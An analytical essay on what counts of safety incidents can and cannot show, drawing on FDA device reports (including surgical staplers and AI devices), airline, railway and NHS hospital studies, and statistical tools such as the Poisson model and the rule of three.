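Since 2018 the FDA has run a narrower scheme, described in its *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program*. For eligible types of device, a manufacturer may combine a quarter's malfunctions into one report for each combination of brand, model and problem. The report gives the number of malfunctions and appears in MAUDE. Manufacturers must still report each death and serious injury separately. The FDA's reason is much the same as in 1997, to free its reviewers for the highest risks, but this time the public can see the totals. Researchers who count records instead of adding up the totals inside them can still undercount malfunctions, because 500 pumps with the same fault in one quarter may appear as a single record.

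### Why the stapler reports eventually worked

The stapler reports did lead to action once the FDA put them together. In March 2019 the agency warned doctors that it had received more than 41,000 individual reports on staplers and staples since 2011, including 366 deaths (Mulero, 2019, *FDA Flags 41,000 Adverse Event Reports Linked to Surgical Staplers, Staples*). It then added the unpublished summaries and the reports from the rest of 2018, which brought the total to 109,997, according to ECRI's *4 Ways to Prevent Harm from Surgical Staplers*. That total included 412 deaths, 11,181 serious injuries and 98,404 malfunctions.

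Until then, staplers had been in the lowest risk class, along with bandages and tongue depressors, and manufacturers could sell them without first submitting anything to the FDA. The FDA's *Safe Use of Surgical Staplers and Staples* describes the agency's April 2019 proposal to move staplers for internal use to a higher class, with a review before sale and mandatory safety measures. An advisory panel supported the change that May, according to an attendee interviewed for KFF Health News's *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*. The FDA later reclassified the staplers.

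These reports were useful partly because the failures were hard to miss. The surgical team can see a stapler jam, or see the patient bleed when it cuts a blood vessel without sealing it. With the Philips foam, people had to work out years later whether the device had caused a disease. The FDA could also check the stapler reports against other evidence, including 207 studies of malfunctions. And it could justify stricter rules without knowing the failure rate, because it was enough to know that staplers had failed many times in ways that could kill.

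But the same facts had been available for years. In a 2004 article, S. Lori Brown, then at the FDA, showed that manufacturers had filed more than 5,100 stapler reports in the first 28 months of the exemption, and called the 112 deaths reported publicly between 1994 and 2001 a "reason for concern". It is unclear what finally made the agency act. KFF Health News says the FDA's review began soon after the KFF investigation appeared in March 2019, but the FDA's letter about the 41,000 reports came out a day after the investigation, so the agency must have started counting before then.

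A much smaller number of reports may be enough if the fault is obvious. *Recalls of Cardiac Implants in the Last Decade* describes a 2004 recall of a stent, a tube that holds an artery open. The balloon used to place the stent sometimes failed to deflate and doctors could not pull it out, which led to three deaths and 43 injuries. Reports may not have been the only evidence behind the recall, but a doctor who cannot remove the balloon knows at once which device has failed and how.

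### When the device works but the answer is wrong

A device that uses AI can fail without anyone noticing, because it may produce a wrong result on time and with no error message. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) looked for such failures in MAUDE and found 943 reports between 2010 and 2023 for 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared.

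Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app, accounted for 63% of the reports. (The researchers also write that fewer than five devices account for over 98%, but the four largest product categories in their table account for only 82%.) The researchers warn against concluding that these two products are unsafe, since nobody knows how often people used them and their manufacturers may be more careful about reporting.

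The number of reports was also a poor guide to how serious the problems were. The glucose monitor had 275 reports, and in some of them users admitted their own mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. A hospital monitoring platform had only two, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Only two of the 943 reports were filed as deaths, and in both the family either said that the device was not involved or gave no sign that it was. Lalani and colleagues found the opposite error.

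Reporters filed 91% of the AI reports as malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. That category suits a pump that runs too fast, but it is hard to apply to a prediction. If software estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy, the software may still have been right, because one in five such patients should be healthy.

Now suppose, as Babic and colleagues do, that the software gives each of 100 patients the same 80% chance of having the disease, and only 30 have it. About 20 should have been healthy, but 70 are, so the software is badly wrong. Yet each of the 70 looks like one of the 20 expected exceptions, so no single doctor has seen a clear malfunction, and the reporting system deals with one patient at a time.

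Other errors are just as hard to report. Software trained on patients in one state may become less accurate when a hospital in another state uses it, or when the local population changes. A skin cancer tool that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin may flag more harmless moles on pale patients. Doctors may ignore a triage tool they find useless, and uselessness is not normally a reportable fault.

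The reports also lack details that would help researchers find these patterns. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and 73% did not specify whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. The codes for device problems don't help much either. The scheme applied in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* has 27 main categories. One is specifically for software, and that category covers ordinary programs and AI together.

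Small numbers of reports about medical software are therefore weak evidence that it is accurate. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 215 reports from 2015 to 2019 under the product codes for stand-alone software, out of 5.1 million for all devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had reported adverse events, while 5.8% had been recalled. Since more devices had been recalled than had reported adverse events, something other than those reports must have revealed the problem in at least some of the recalled devices.

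### Following patients instead of waiting for reports

Comparing predictions with outcomes for all 100 patients is the way to catch the software that gives everyone an 80% risk. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in a device's training data and conditions of use, with checks on its performance.

Registries and active surveillance apply the same idea to ordinary devices. A registry enrols patients who receive a particular device and follows them whether or not they do well, so it supplies the number of patients exposed, which MAUDE lacks. Active surveillance searches hospital records or insurance claims for signs of harm without waiting for anyone to file a report. A recall or a newspaper story should affect the results of either method much less, because researchers have already decided whom to follow and what to look for.

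For this to work, the records must show which device each patient received. The FDA has set up unique codes for devices, and Everhart and colleagues recommend adding them to insurance claims and electronic health records. In 2019, when the FDA had been working on a national system for seven years, Shuren called active surveillance "the future of medical device safety signal detection". An editorial published with Everhart's study in 2025 still called for support for the national system.

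Registries have their own weaknesses. The FDA required the maker of the Sapien 3 heart valve to track every recipient in a registry, then let the company report deaths from it in batches of up to 297, partly to avoid duplicates. An FDA spokeswoman acknowledged that registry data often lack the detail of an individual death report. Abbott, which makes the MitraClip, said the registry data it received did not identify patients, so it could not easily tell whether it had already reported a death.

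Routine records also capture harm better than they capture near misses. If a stapler jams and the surgeon sews the wound by hand without further trouble, the insurance claim may show only a successful operation. The FDA will learn about the jam only if someone reports it.

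## Do organisations that report more incidents have fewer accidents?

A hospital that persuades its surgeons to report every jammed stapler will record more incidents than one that does not, and it may well be safer. But its higher count could also mean that its staplers jam more often. To find out which explanation is more common, researchers have compared incident reports with deaths and accidents in airlines, railways and hospitals, and have mostly found little or no relationship. These findings weaken the case for treating a high count as either good or bad news.

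### What each reading predicts

If incident counts mainly reflect weak controls, organisations that report more incidents per flight or per patient should also have more accidents. A rise in reported incidents should coincide with a rise in accidents or come shortly before one.

If incident counts mainly reflect vigilance, the organisations with the most reports should have the fewest accidents, because staff notice and report hazards and managers deal with them before anyone gets hurt. Organisations that report more should also have better safety cultures, and accidents should fall some time after reports rise, since fixing hazards takes time.

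Elvik and Voll (2014), in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, derive both predictions for Norway's railways. They add a third possibility, that staff report events they used to ignore but handle them no differently, so reports rise while accidents stay the same. The only difference from vigilance is that nobody acts on the extra reports.

Several of these effects can cancel each other out. Suppose accidents are proportional to control failures. If every organisation recorded the same share of its failures, incident rates and accident rates would rise together. The relationship reverses only if organisations with worse controls record a much smaller share. An organisation whose controls fail twice as often as another's must record less than half the other's share to have the lower incident count, as the invented Operator B did. If it recorded exactly half the share,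 the counts would match, and a researcher who compared many such organisations would find no relationship between incidents and accidents, even though control quality and reporting varied widely.

### Heinrich's ratio

In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio of one major injury to 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure no one. Safety managers still quote it. If the ratio were fixed, they could count minor events to track the risk of major injuries, which are too rare to measure directly. A factory with 600 no-injury accidents a year could expect two major injuries, and if it halved its no-injury accidents, it could expect one.

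Reporting minor events can help prevent serious ones only if they share causes. Sometimes they do. A worker who slips on an oily floor may bruise an elbow or fracture his skull, and cleaning the floor prevents both injuries. ICAO's note that an accident and a serious incident differ only in the result reflects the same idea.

The usual criticism of Heinrich's ratio is that many minor events have nothing to do with the worst accidents. Fewer slips in a refinery will not stop a gas leak, and a manager who watches only the injury count may think the plant is safe when it is at risk of an explosion. Defenders can answer that Heinrich was comparing outcomes of the same kind of accident, so slips were never supposed to predict explosions. That defence is sensible, but it means replacing the single ratio with a separate one for each kind of accident.

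The ratio of reported incidents to accidents can also change quickly. According to Elvik and Voll, staff on Norway's main railway lines reported 2,722 incidents in 2002 and 15,995 in 2011, when there were about 500 incidents for each accident. There were 43 accidents in 2001, and if 2002 had about as many, the ratio that year was only about 60 to one. People may simply have reported more of the incidents that happened, so this doesn't disprove a fixed ratio among all events. But nobody can use reports to predict accidents if the ratio can grow eightfold in nine years.

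The Norwegian count included burnt-out bulbs, cracked windows and badly maintained platforms. It also included nearly 700 cases a year in which a train passed a stop signal. These were often harmless, although they sound much more alarming. The most common cause was a faulty signal that turned red although the track ahead was clear. In other cases a traffic manager had changed the signal too late for the train to stop, and could phone the driver to explain. A collision was possible when a train passed a correct signal protecting an occupied stretch of track, but some of those trains were moving very slowly in a shunting yard. Thousands of trains passed stop signals after 2000 without a collision.

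Repairing the faulty signals would therefore reduce the count without directly removing the most dangerous events. It might still help indirectly, because so many false alarms could make drivers respect signals less, as Elvik and Voll point out.

American aviation does not fit a fixed ratio either. Reported accidents and incidents per 100,000 flights doubled on the major domestic airlines between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while a passenger's risk of death fell by two-thirds (Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, Flight Safety Foundation, 2000). The risk of death per reported event therefore fell by about five-sixths.

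Incident counts are most plausibly a guide to the risk of accidents when they cover a narrow class of events. A surgical stapler that jams harmlessly in one operation may cause fatal bleeding in the next, so counting jams is a reasonable way to look for that danger. Adding the jams to a hospital's patient falls and lost test results would make the total a worse guide to any of the three problems.

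### Airlines with more incidents

The Flight Safety Foundation article also compares individual airlines by the risk that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it. Barnett and Wang calculated this by adding up the proportion of passengers killed in each fatal accident and dividing the total by the number of flights. If 4 flights in 10 million have fatal accidents that kill 60% of their passengers on average, the risk is 2.4 in 10 million, or about one in 4.2 million. A crash that kills everyone on board counts the same whether the aircraft was full or half empty.

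They then calculated the correlation between this risk and each major US airline's rate of non-fatal events from January 1990 to March 1996. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose in perfect step, −1 that one fell as the other rose, and 0 that there was no such relationship.

| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
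| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Barnett and Wang found that airlines with more non-fatal events had slightly lower death risks, and that the correlation was more negative for more serious events. If minor and serious events shared causes, airlines with more non-fatal events should have had higher death risks, and the correlation should have been more positive for more serious events. They concluded that non-fatal events are important for preventing accidents but don't help measure an airline's current safety.

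The data are too limited to infer that serious accidents make an airline safer. Few American airlines were large enough to qualify, and with ten of them a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The death risks were also very unstable. Between 1987 and 1996 the established national airlines had only 15 accidents that killed passengers in 44.7 million flights. USAir's risk was about five times that of the others in that decade, but about a fifth of theirs in the decade before.

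Barnett and Wang calculated that differences that large had an 11% chance of occurring even if all the airlines were equally safe. If they were, no incident rate could have predicted which airline would have the next fatal crash. The study is therefore a good reason not to choose an airline by its incident count, but weak evidence on whether reporting prevents accidents.

### Hospitals with more reports

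Hospital deaths are common enough to allow a better test. In 2003 the National Health Service set up the National Reporting and Learning System to collect reports of events that harmed or could have harmed patients in England.

*Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) examined reports from all of England's acute hospitals over 18 months. Hospitals with higher reporting rates scored better on safety culture in a staff survey and were rated better for risk management. Slips, trips and falls made up a smaller share of their reports, which suggests their staff were reporting more of other kinds of incident. But reporting rates had no apparent association with death rates.

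That might have been because the system was new and staff reported little. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety*, repeated the comparison using 399,751 reports from 2011, when reporting was much more common. Their data covered 148 trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. They found a correlation of −0.01 between reports per 100 admissions and a mortality ratio, which is the number of deaths divided by the number expected from patients' age, sex and illnesses. If the comparison included all 148 trusts, the true correlation is unlikely to be stronger than about 0.17 in either direction.

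We would expect a result this close to zero if extra reports changed nothing, or if worse hospitals had more incidents but reported a smaller share of them. The mortality ratio may also be a poor measure of safety, since many people who die in hospital would have died whatever the staff did. Howell and colleagues cite research that found only a weak association between this ratio and the proportion of deaths that were avoidable.

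The staff survey helps a little in choosing between these explanations. Trusts had higher reporting rates if more of their staff said they had reported an incident in the past month (correlation 0.18). The correlation with the share who had *seen* an incident was only 0.09, which could easily be due to chance, but so could the difference between the two correlations. Reporting was also higher where staff thought the trust encouraged it (0.26) and lower where they thought it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). The strongest of these relationships accounts for only about 7% of the variation between trusts, but they suggest that reporting rates depend at least partly on how managers treat people who report.

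The study's abstract also states that hospitals with more reports faced significantly fewer negligence claims. Its tables do not support this, because the correlation was only −0.15 and could have been due to chance. Hospitals with more claims did have more reports of actual harm. The researchers suggest that staff may document an injury more carefully when they expect a lawsuit.

*A culture of openness is associated with lower mortality rates* (Toffolutti and Stuckler, 2019) found more encouraging results using staff surveys instead of report counts. It scored 137 English trusts on openness, meaning roughly how freely staff can disclose and discuss errors. Each extra point was associated with 6.48% lower mortality, according to EurekAlert!'s *When doctors and nurses can disclose and discuss errors, hospital mortality rates* (2019). The score rose from 13.63 to 16.49 between 2012 and 2014.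 If openness caused the whole difference in mortality, that rise would have cut deaths by about 17% in two years, which seems far too much. Well-run hospitals may be both more open and better at treating patients. Even if openness does save lives, a count of reports measures it only indirectly.

We have to use these hospital studies in place of device evidence because MAUDE has no exposure figures, so nobody could run the same test with it alone. The hospital results are a reasonable guide to what makes a nurse report a faulty pump, but a much poorer guide to how the manufacturer then decides whether it must report the fault to the FDA.

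### When accidents become very rare

Only two passengers were killed on Norwegian railways between 2002 and 2011, too few for Elvik and Voll to learn much from, so they used the ratio of all accidents to reported incidents. This ratio fell steeply until 2007, which they took as a sign that the railways were controlling hazards better. A fall in the ratio doesn't show this, because it falls whenever people report more, even if safety stays the same. The FAA's System Risk Event Rate had the same flaw. Elvik and Voll conclude that the evidence as a whole is ambiguous, and that the growth in reports does not seem to mean that accidents are becoming more likely.

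The French safety researcher René Amalberti argued in 2001 that reported errors no longer help predict accidents in systems where the chance of disaster is below about one in ten million per operation. Controls in these systems stop almost any single error, so the remaining accidents come from unusual combinations of small problems, none of which would look dangerous on its own.

On Norway's electric railways, for example, a passenger train that leaves a station against a red signal can hit another train only if several things go wrong together. The driver and the conductor must both misread the signal, the automatic brakes must fail to stop the train, and the traffic managers who watch all the trains must fail to stop it by phoning the driver or cutting the power. Counting how often drivers pass red signals is a poor way to estimate how often everything else will fail at the same time. The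 few accidents that do happen don't help much either. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes that it can be hard to tell whether the conditions before an accident were warning signs or coincidences.

Good controls can also make people less careful. Some Norwegian train drivers relied on the automatic brakes to stop the train. At the Alnabru freight yard in Oslo, staff did not know of a rule requiring them to apply the parking brake on any train left for more than four hours. The yard had operated for nearly forty years without a serious accident when, in March 2010, an operator released the brakes in the track by mistake and a set of empty container wagons rolled down to the harbour. Staff who did not know the rule would not have reported breaking it, so the count of reported violations could have stayed at zero throughout.

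The collision near Washington partly counters Amalberti's argument. American airlines were extremely safe, but the danger did not come from a combination of factors that nobody could have recognised. Pilots and controllers had reported close calls for years, and controllers had proposed moving the helicopter route. These reports identified the hazard, although their number could not have predicted the crash. The important report is easier to pick out after an accident, and other places with worrying reports have had no collision. Amalberti's argument is therefore much stronger against using totals than against using individual reports.

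### Reports as a reason to investigate

In 2016 the patient safety researcher Carl Macrae argued that hospitals had copied aviation's reporting forms and databases but not the investigators who act on what people report. A report is one person's partial account, often written before anyone knows the facts. It is meant to prompt an investigation, so its value depends on the quality of that investigation and the improvements that follow.

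Macrae objected to treating reports as a measure of safety, and also to the slogan that more reports are always better. A fall in reports may mean that a problem has become rarer, or that staff have got used to it. If the same problem keeps appearing, staff are reporting it well but the hospital is learning poorly from the reports. He noted that about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents reported to the national system were falls, which hospitals could probably count better in other ways. He was less worried about biased reporting. If a warning about a faulty drip makes nurses look for more faulty drips, the statistics can no longer be used to track trends, but investigators learn more.

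There are two good reasons to count one kind of event for a particular purpose, though neither makes a hospital's total number of reports a measure of its safety. First, more than a million reports arrive each year, too many for investigators to look into them all, so someone has to decide which come first, and numbers can help. The FDA acted on surgical staplers after combining tens of thousands of reports, although a single jam might have seemed like bad luck. Second, Macrae's own standard requires measurement. A hospital that changes how it stores a dangerous drug needs to know whether fewer patients then receive it by mistake, and an investigator's confidence in the change is not enough to show that.

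### Telling a good rise from a bad one

Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 incident reports one year and 2,000 the next, with the same number of patients. Each year, reviewers read a random sample of patients' notes and estimate how many reportable events really happened. The table compares two possible causes of the rise.

| | First year | Second year, if reporting improved | Second year, if control got worse |
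|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Reports of serious harm | 50 | 55 | 100 |
| Events estimated from the notes | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Reports per 100 estimated events | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The severity mix is the easiest of these to check. Serious events are harder to ignore, so better reporting should mostly add reports of minor events, while worse control should add reports of both. The number of serious events is a safer measure than their share of the total, because the share falls whenever someone reports another minor event.

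Even the number of serious events reported can mislead if detection of those events improves too, as it probably did when the FAA automated its count of controller errors. The mix of severities also depends on who reports. In Howell and colleagues' data, the odds that a report concerned a death were about three times as high if it came from a clinician as from other staff, while pharmacies reported the most near misses. A campaign to encourage pharmacists to report would therefore make the mix look milder even if care had not changed.

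Comparing reports with independently detected events gives better evidence, because it separates changes in reporting from changes in the number of events. Howell and colleagues cite a review of patients' notes which found that the national system captured about 5% of the errors that harmed patients. An American government report found that 14% of Medicare patients' adverse events reached hospital reporting systems. If a hospital's share rose from 5% to 14%, its reports would nearly triple even if the number of harmful events stayed the same.

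The reviewers must use the same definition every year, and they will not find near misses that nobody wrote down. Airlines have an advantage because they can check pilots' reports against flight recordings.

It takes time to see whether reports lead to fixes. Patient Safety Learning's *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) summarises an argument that reporting systems receive more reports than they can handle, and should concentrate on helping each hospital or clinic learn from its own. If a hospital does learn from its reports, those about a particular problem should rise as staff become aware of it and fall once it is fixed, while reports of other problems continue at about the same rate. If reports of all problems fall together, staff may have stopped reporting.

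A record that managers have "closed" a report is much weaker evidence, because the remedy may not work or may create a new danger. The parking brake that could have held the wagons at Alnabru had contributed to a fatal accident in 1993. A Norwegian driver set off with the brake on, noticed smoke after about 10 kilometres and got out to release it. The locomotive then rolled away and hit a local train, killing several people.

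## How much can a small count, or a count of zero, prove?

The Alnabru freight yard went nearly forty years without a serious accident, but that record was statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one accident every 13 years. When events are rare, chance can make poor control look good or good control look bad, even if people notice and report every event.

### Chance at a control tower

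The usual model for rare events is the Poisson distribution. If an organisation expects an average of λ events in a year, the probability of exactly N events is λ^N × e^−λ / N!, where e is about 2.718 and N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N. The probability of no events is e^−λ. Counts usually fall within about twice the square root of λ on either side of the average, so an organisation that expects 100 events will usually record between 80 and 120, and one that expects four will usually record between zero and eight.

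In a 2003 letter to Congress, GAO reported that FAA towers averaged 6.7 operational errors per million operations in fiscal 2002. At that rate, a tower that handles 150,000 operations a year, or about 410 a day, would average one error a year. The table compares that tower with an equally busy one where controllers make errors twice as often, assuming that both record every error.

| Errors in a year | Tower at the average rate | Tower at twice the average rate |
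|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 13% |
| One | 37% | 27% |
| Two | 18% | 27% |
| Three or more | 8% | 33% |

In about 39% of years, the worse tower would record no more errors than the better one. Even ten years of data would leave some doubt. The towers would then have about 10 and 20 errors, and two equally safe towers would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. If the FAA ranked 100 identical average towers by one year's errors, about 37 would have no errors and about eight would have at least three times their expected number.

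Congress had asked GAO whether error data could show which types of facility were less safe, such as towers staffed by contractors or by the FAA. GAO replied that error rates alone could not, because errors are rare, one type of tower might report a smaller share of its errors, and towers differ in traffic density, weather, and the age and experience of their controllers. GAO suggested modelling rare events over several years and allowing for these differences, but warned that this would still depend on reliable data. The severity ratings that the FAA had introduced in 2001 were also doubtful, since the FAA had rated one error as moderate although the aircraft were less than 12 seconds from colliding.

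Auditors judged individual facilities by changes from one year to the next. In a report quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2003), they complained that 13 of the 27 facilities with the most errors had made no progress in fiscal 2002, although total errors fell by 11%. Suppose each of the 27 had an expected count of 30 errors in 2001 and 11% fewer in 2002. By chance alone, nine or ten of them would still have recorded at least as many errors in 2002 as in 2001, and 13 would not be surprising.

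Chance matters less in national totals, but it can still determine whether an agency meets a target. White House performance figures list 674, 662, 679, 638 and 681 of the most severe operational errors for 2001 to 2005. Assuming a Poisson distribution, these counts vary no more than chance would produce if the underlying average stayed at 667 a year. The FAA missed its target every year from 2002, but at that average, it would have had about a one-in-eight chance of meeting the 2005 target of 637 without improving anything.

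The Poisson model works even if some operations are riskier than others, as long as the mix stays the same and one event does not make another more likely. It fails when the risk changes from year to year, perhaps because of bad weather, or when events come in batches, as the 147 reclassified landings in Southern California did. If each cause produces about ten events, counts vary about three times as much as the model predicts. A count is therefore usually at least as uncertain as the model predicts.

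### What zero rules out

Suppose an event has the same probability, p, in each of n independent operations. The chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If p were higher, at least one event would occur more than 95% of the time. With a count of zero, the upper limit on p is therefore about 3/n at 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three, and it works well when n is above about 30. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

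In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule when keyhole surgery was spreading and some were claiming no deaths or even no complications. Sixty operations without a death rule out only a death rate above 5%. Similarly, 150,000 operations without an error at a tower rule out only an error rate above 20 per million, which is three times the national average. The tower would need three years without an error to show that its rate was below average.

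All this assumes that someone would have noticed and reported any event. If only some events reach the count, the chance that an operation adds to it is p × detection share × reporting share, and the bound becomes:

**upper bound on the event rate = 3 / (n × detection share × reporting share)**

The table applies this to 100,000 operations without a single report.

| Share of events that reach the count | Upper bound per 100,000 operations |
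|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 72%, as at the invented Operator A | 4.2 |
| 20%, as at the invented Operator B | 15 |
| 5%, as for harmful errors in England's hospital reporting system | 60 |

With Operator B's 20%, the tower would need 15 years without a recorded error, instead of three, to show that its true rate was below 6.7 per million. These bounds cover only events above the reporting threshold. To bound the rate of control failures, we would also have to divide them by the share of failures that cross the threshold.

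Multiplying the count cannot replace this calculation. To allow for under-reporting of drug side-effects, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests repeating the analysis with the number of cases multiplied by up to ten. That is sensible with five cases, but it leaves a count of zero unchanged.

The shares are rarely known exactly, so a cautious analyst would use the lowest plausible values. If the detection share could be close to zero, the count gives no useful bound. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point that hearing of no burglaries from 99% of a city's people is much better evidence that burglary is rare than hearing of none from 10%.

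The rule can also be used to estimate how often people report incidents. The Army's near-miss system had no reports of any of the 687 helicopter passes within 1,000 feet of other aircraft near Washington. If those were all separate Army events that pilots should have reported, the reporting rate was probably below 0.5%.

The rule of three gives an upper limit, and treating it as a best estimate can greatly overstate a risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes guidance that drug companies should use the rule for side-effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale. If 300 people took the drug in trials, the limit is 1%, even if the side-effect occurs in one patient in 100,000.

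Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate of the risk when no events have occurred in n trials. They apply it to a hospital where two of 500 feeding tubes had caused complications, a rate of 0.4%. After the hospital began checking each tube with an X-ray, it inserted 125 tubes with no known complications. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.4%, well above the old rate, while their formula gives 0.32%, which they interpret as a reduction in risk. But if the X-rays had made no difference and the rate had stayed at 0.4%, the hospital would have had a 61% chance of seeing no complications in 125 tubes. The formula gives a reasonable guess at the risk, but the absence of complications is very weak evidence that the X-rays helped.

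### Injury rates at ten companies

American companies often judge safety by the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked. Those hours are roughly a year's work for 100 full-time employees. Companies use the rate to choose contractors and assess managers, and often publish it to two decimal places. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) calculates how precise it is. Each company in the table below has a TRIR of 1.0.

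| Injuries | Hours worked | 95% confidence interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 0.18 to 5.66 |
| 5 | 1 million | 0.43 to 2.34 |
| 50 | 10 million | 0.76 to 1.32 |
| 250 | 50 million | 0.88 to 1.13 |

A company would need about 300 million hours of work, or a year's work by 150,000 people, to narrow the interval to between 0.95 and 1.05, so few companies could justify reporting the rate to even one decimal place.

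Hallowell and colleagues also compare two imaginary companies, one with seven injuries in 980,000 hours (a TRIR of 1.4) and the other with 24 in 6 million (0.8). They correctly call the records indistinguishable, but their reason is wrong. They say the second company's interval fits entirely within the first's, but the second's runs from 0.54 to 1.19 and the first's from 0.69 to 2.95. Their conclusion holds because, if the companies had the same underlying rate, the first would have at least seven of the 31 injuries about one time in seven.

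The researchers then tested the measure on 15 years of monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction companies. For each company, they fitted several statistical models to past injury rates, chose the best one and tested how well it predicted rates that had not been used to fit it. They concluded that TRIR is "96-98% random", because the best model predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials. They needed at least 100 months of data for reasonable predictions, and over that time a company may change its managers, methods and type of work.

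The 96% to 98% is not the share of the variation in injury rates that was due to chance. Hallowell and colleagues do not explain how close a prediction had to be to count as correct. If it had to match exactly, even a perfect model would usually fail. For a company known to average 100 injuries a year, the best guess would be 100, which would be right only 4% of the time. The intervals in the table are therefore better evidence of the problem than the 96% to 98%.

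The study's total of 3.26 trillion hours is also doubtful, because it would require ten companies to employ about 109 million full-time workers between them. Perhaps the researchers meant billion. The mistake would not affect the table, which depends only on the counts and hours shown.

The study found no association between injury rates and deaths, and the researchers argue that the two have different causes. They may be right, but the ten companies in the study probably had few deaths, and if injury rates are mostly noise, the study could have missed a real relationship.

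### What two reporting channels both miss

All these calculations become more useful if we can estimate the share of events that nobody records. One way is to compare two reporting channels. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by tagging one catch, releasing it and checking how many fish in a second catch have tags. If 40% of them do, the first catch probably contained about 40% of the fish in the lake. For incidents, the formula is:

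**estimated total = events in channel A × events in channel B / events in both**

The formula works only if the channels are independent, meaning that an event's presence in one channel doesn't change its chance of being in the other. Suppose there are 1,000 events, and supervisors and controllers each record 400. If every event has a 40% chance of reaching each channel, about 160 will be in both, and the formula gives the right total of 1,000.

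Now suppose half of the events are obvious, with a 70% chance of reaching each channel, and half are subtle, with a 10% chance. Each channel still records 400, but 250 events are in both, so the formula gives a total of only 640. That implies 90 events reached neither channel, when the true number is 450. This kind of dependence makes the estimated total too low. If people use one channel instead of the other, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high.

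Controllers' confidential ATSAP reports and the FAA's official incident database were two such channels. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012) found that about half of ATSAP's event reports described events that were not in the official database when a committee reviewed them. If the channels were independent, the database would contain about half of all such events.

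The detailed figures for fiscal 2011 suggest a smaller share. The committees matched 3,194 reports to events in the database and classed 5,279 as unknown. The remaining reports went into a third category, for events that might not have been reportable. If that category is excluded, the database contained 38% of the events. If the same share applied to operational errors, the 1,895 that the FAA recorded that year would mean that about 5,000 occurred.

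But the two channels were not independent. Serious errors are harder to overlook, and software at the en route centres could record an error whether or not the controller mentioned it. The committees also ignored some filing deadlines, which the auditors pointed out let a controller wait to report an error until somebody seemed likely to discover it. These factors would increase the overlap, so the database's true share would be below 38%. But some controllers may have filed an ATSAP report instead of telling a supervisor, which would reduce the overlap. The auditors did not measure either effect. The increase seems more likely to be the larger effect, since it has several causes, but 38% is not a reliable upper limit.

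Automatic detection does not provide a clear check on this estimate, because the result depends on which 2012 count is used. *Incidents of Airplanes Flying Too Close Together Doubled in 2012* (Bellamy, 2013) reports that the FAA counted 4,394 losses of separation that year and attributed the increase to a system that recorded them automatically. The 1,895 operational errors of fiscal 2011 are 43% of that number, which is close to 38%, but they are 76% of the 2,509 operational errors that Guzzetti estimated as the most there might have been in fiscal 2012.

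Neither comparison is a fair test. The 4,394 losses may include some that controllers did not cause, and Guzzetti's estimate was uncertain. The software and ATSAP also covered different events. FAA's *Management Challenge* describes the software as collecting radar alerts for airborne losses of separation near airports, whereas controllers could also report potential losses and other hazards through ATSAP. The actual number of errors may have changed between the two years. For a proper check, the FAA would have to run the software alongside the old reporting system at the same facilities and match the events one by one.

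### Testing a change between two years

If two years have the same exposure and nothing else has changed, each event is equally likely to fall in either year. To compare large counts, we can divide the difference between them by the square root of their sum. If the years were equally safe, the result would be above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time. If exposure differs, the expected share of events changes with it, so a year with 60% of the two years' flights should have about 60% of the events.

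With small counts, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly. A tower that recorded no errors last year would have to record six this year for the change to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For a tower that averages one error a year, six would be an extreme deterioration. A manager who tests 100 unchanged facilities at this level can also expect up to five false alarms.

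The choice of years matters too. Serious runway incursions tripled from 6 in fiscal 2010 to 18 in fiscal 2012, and equally safe years would produce a change that large only about 2% of the time. But 2010 had the lowest of the seven annual counts in Guzzetti's testimony (31, 24, 25, 12, 6, 7 and 18), and the 2012 count was almost exactly their average. The seven counts vary far more than the Poisson model predicts, so something did change during the period, but comparing only 2010 with 2012 exaggerates the deterioration.

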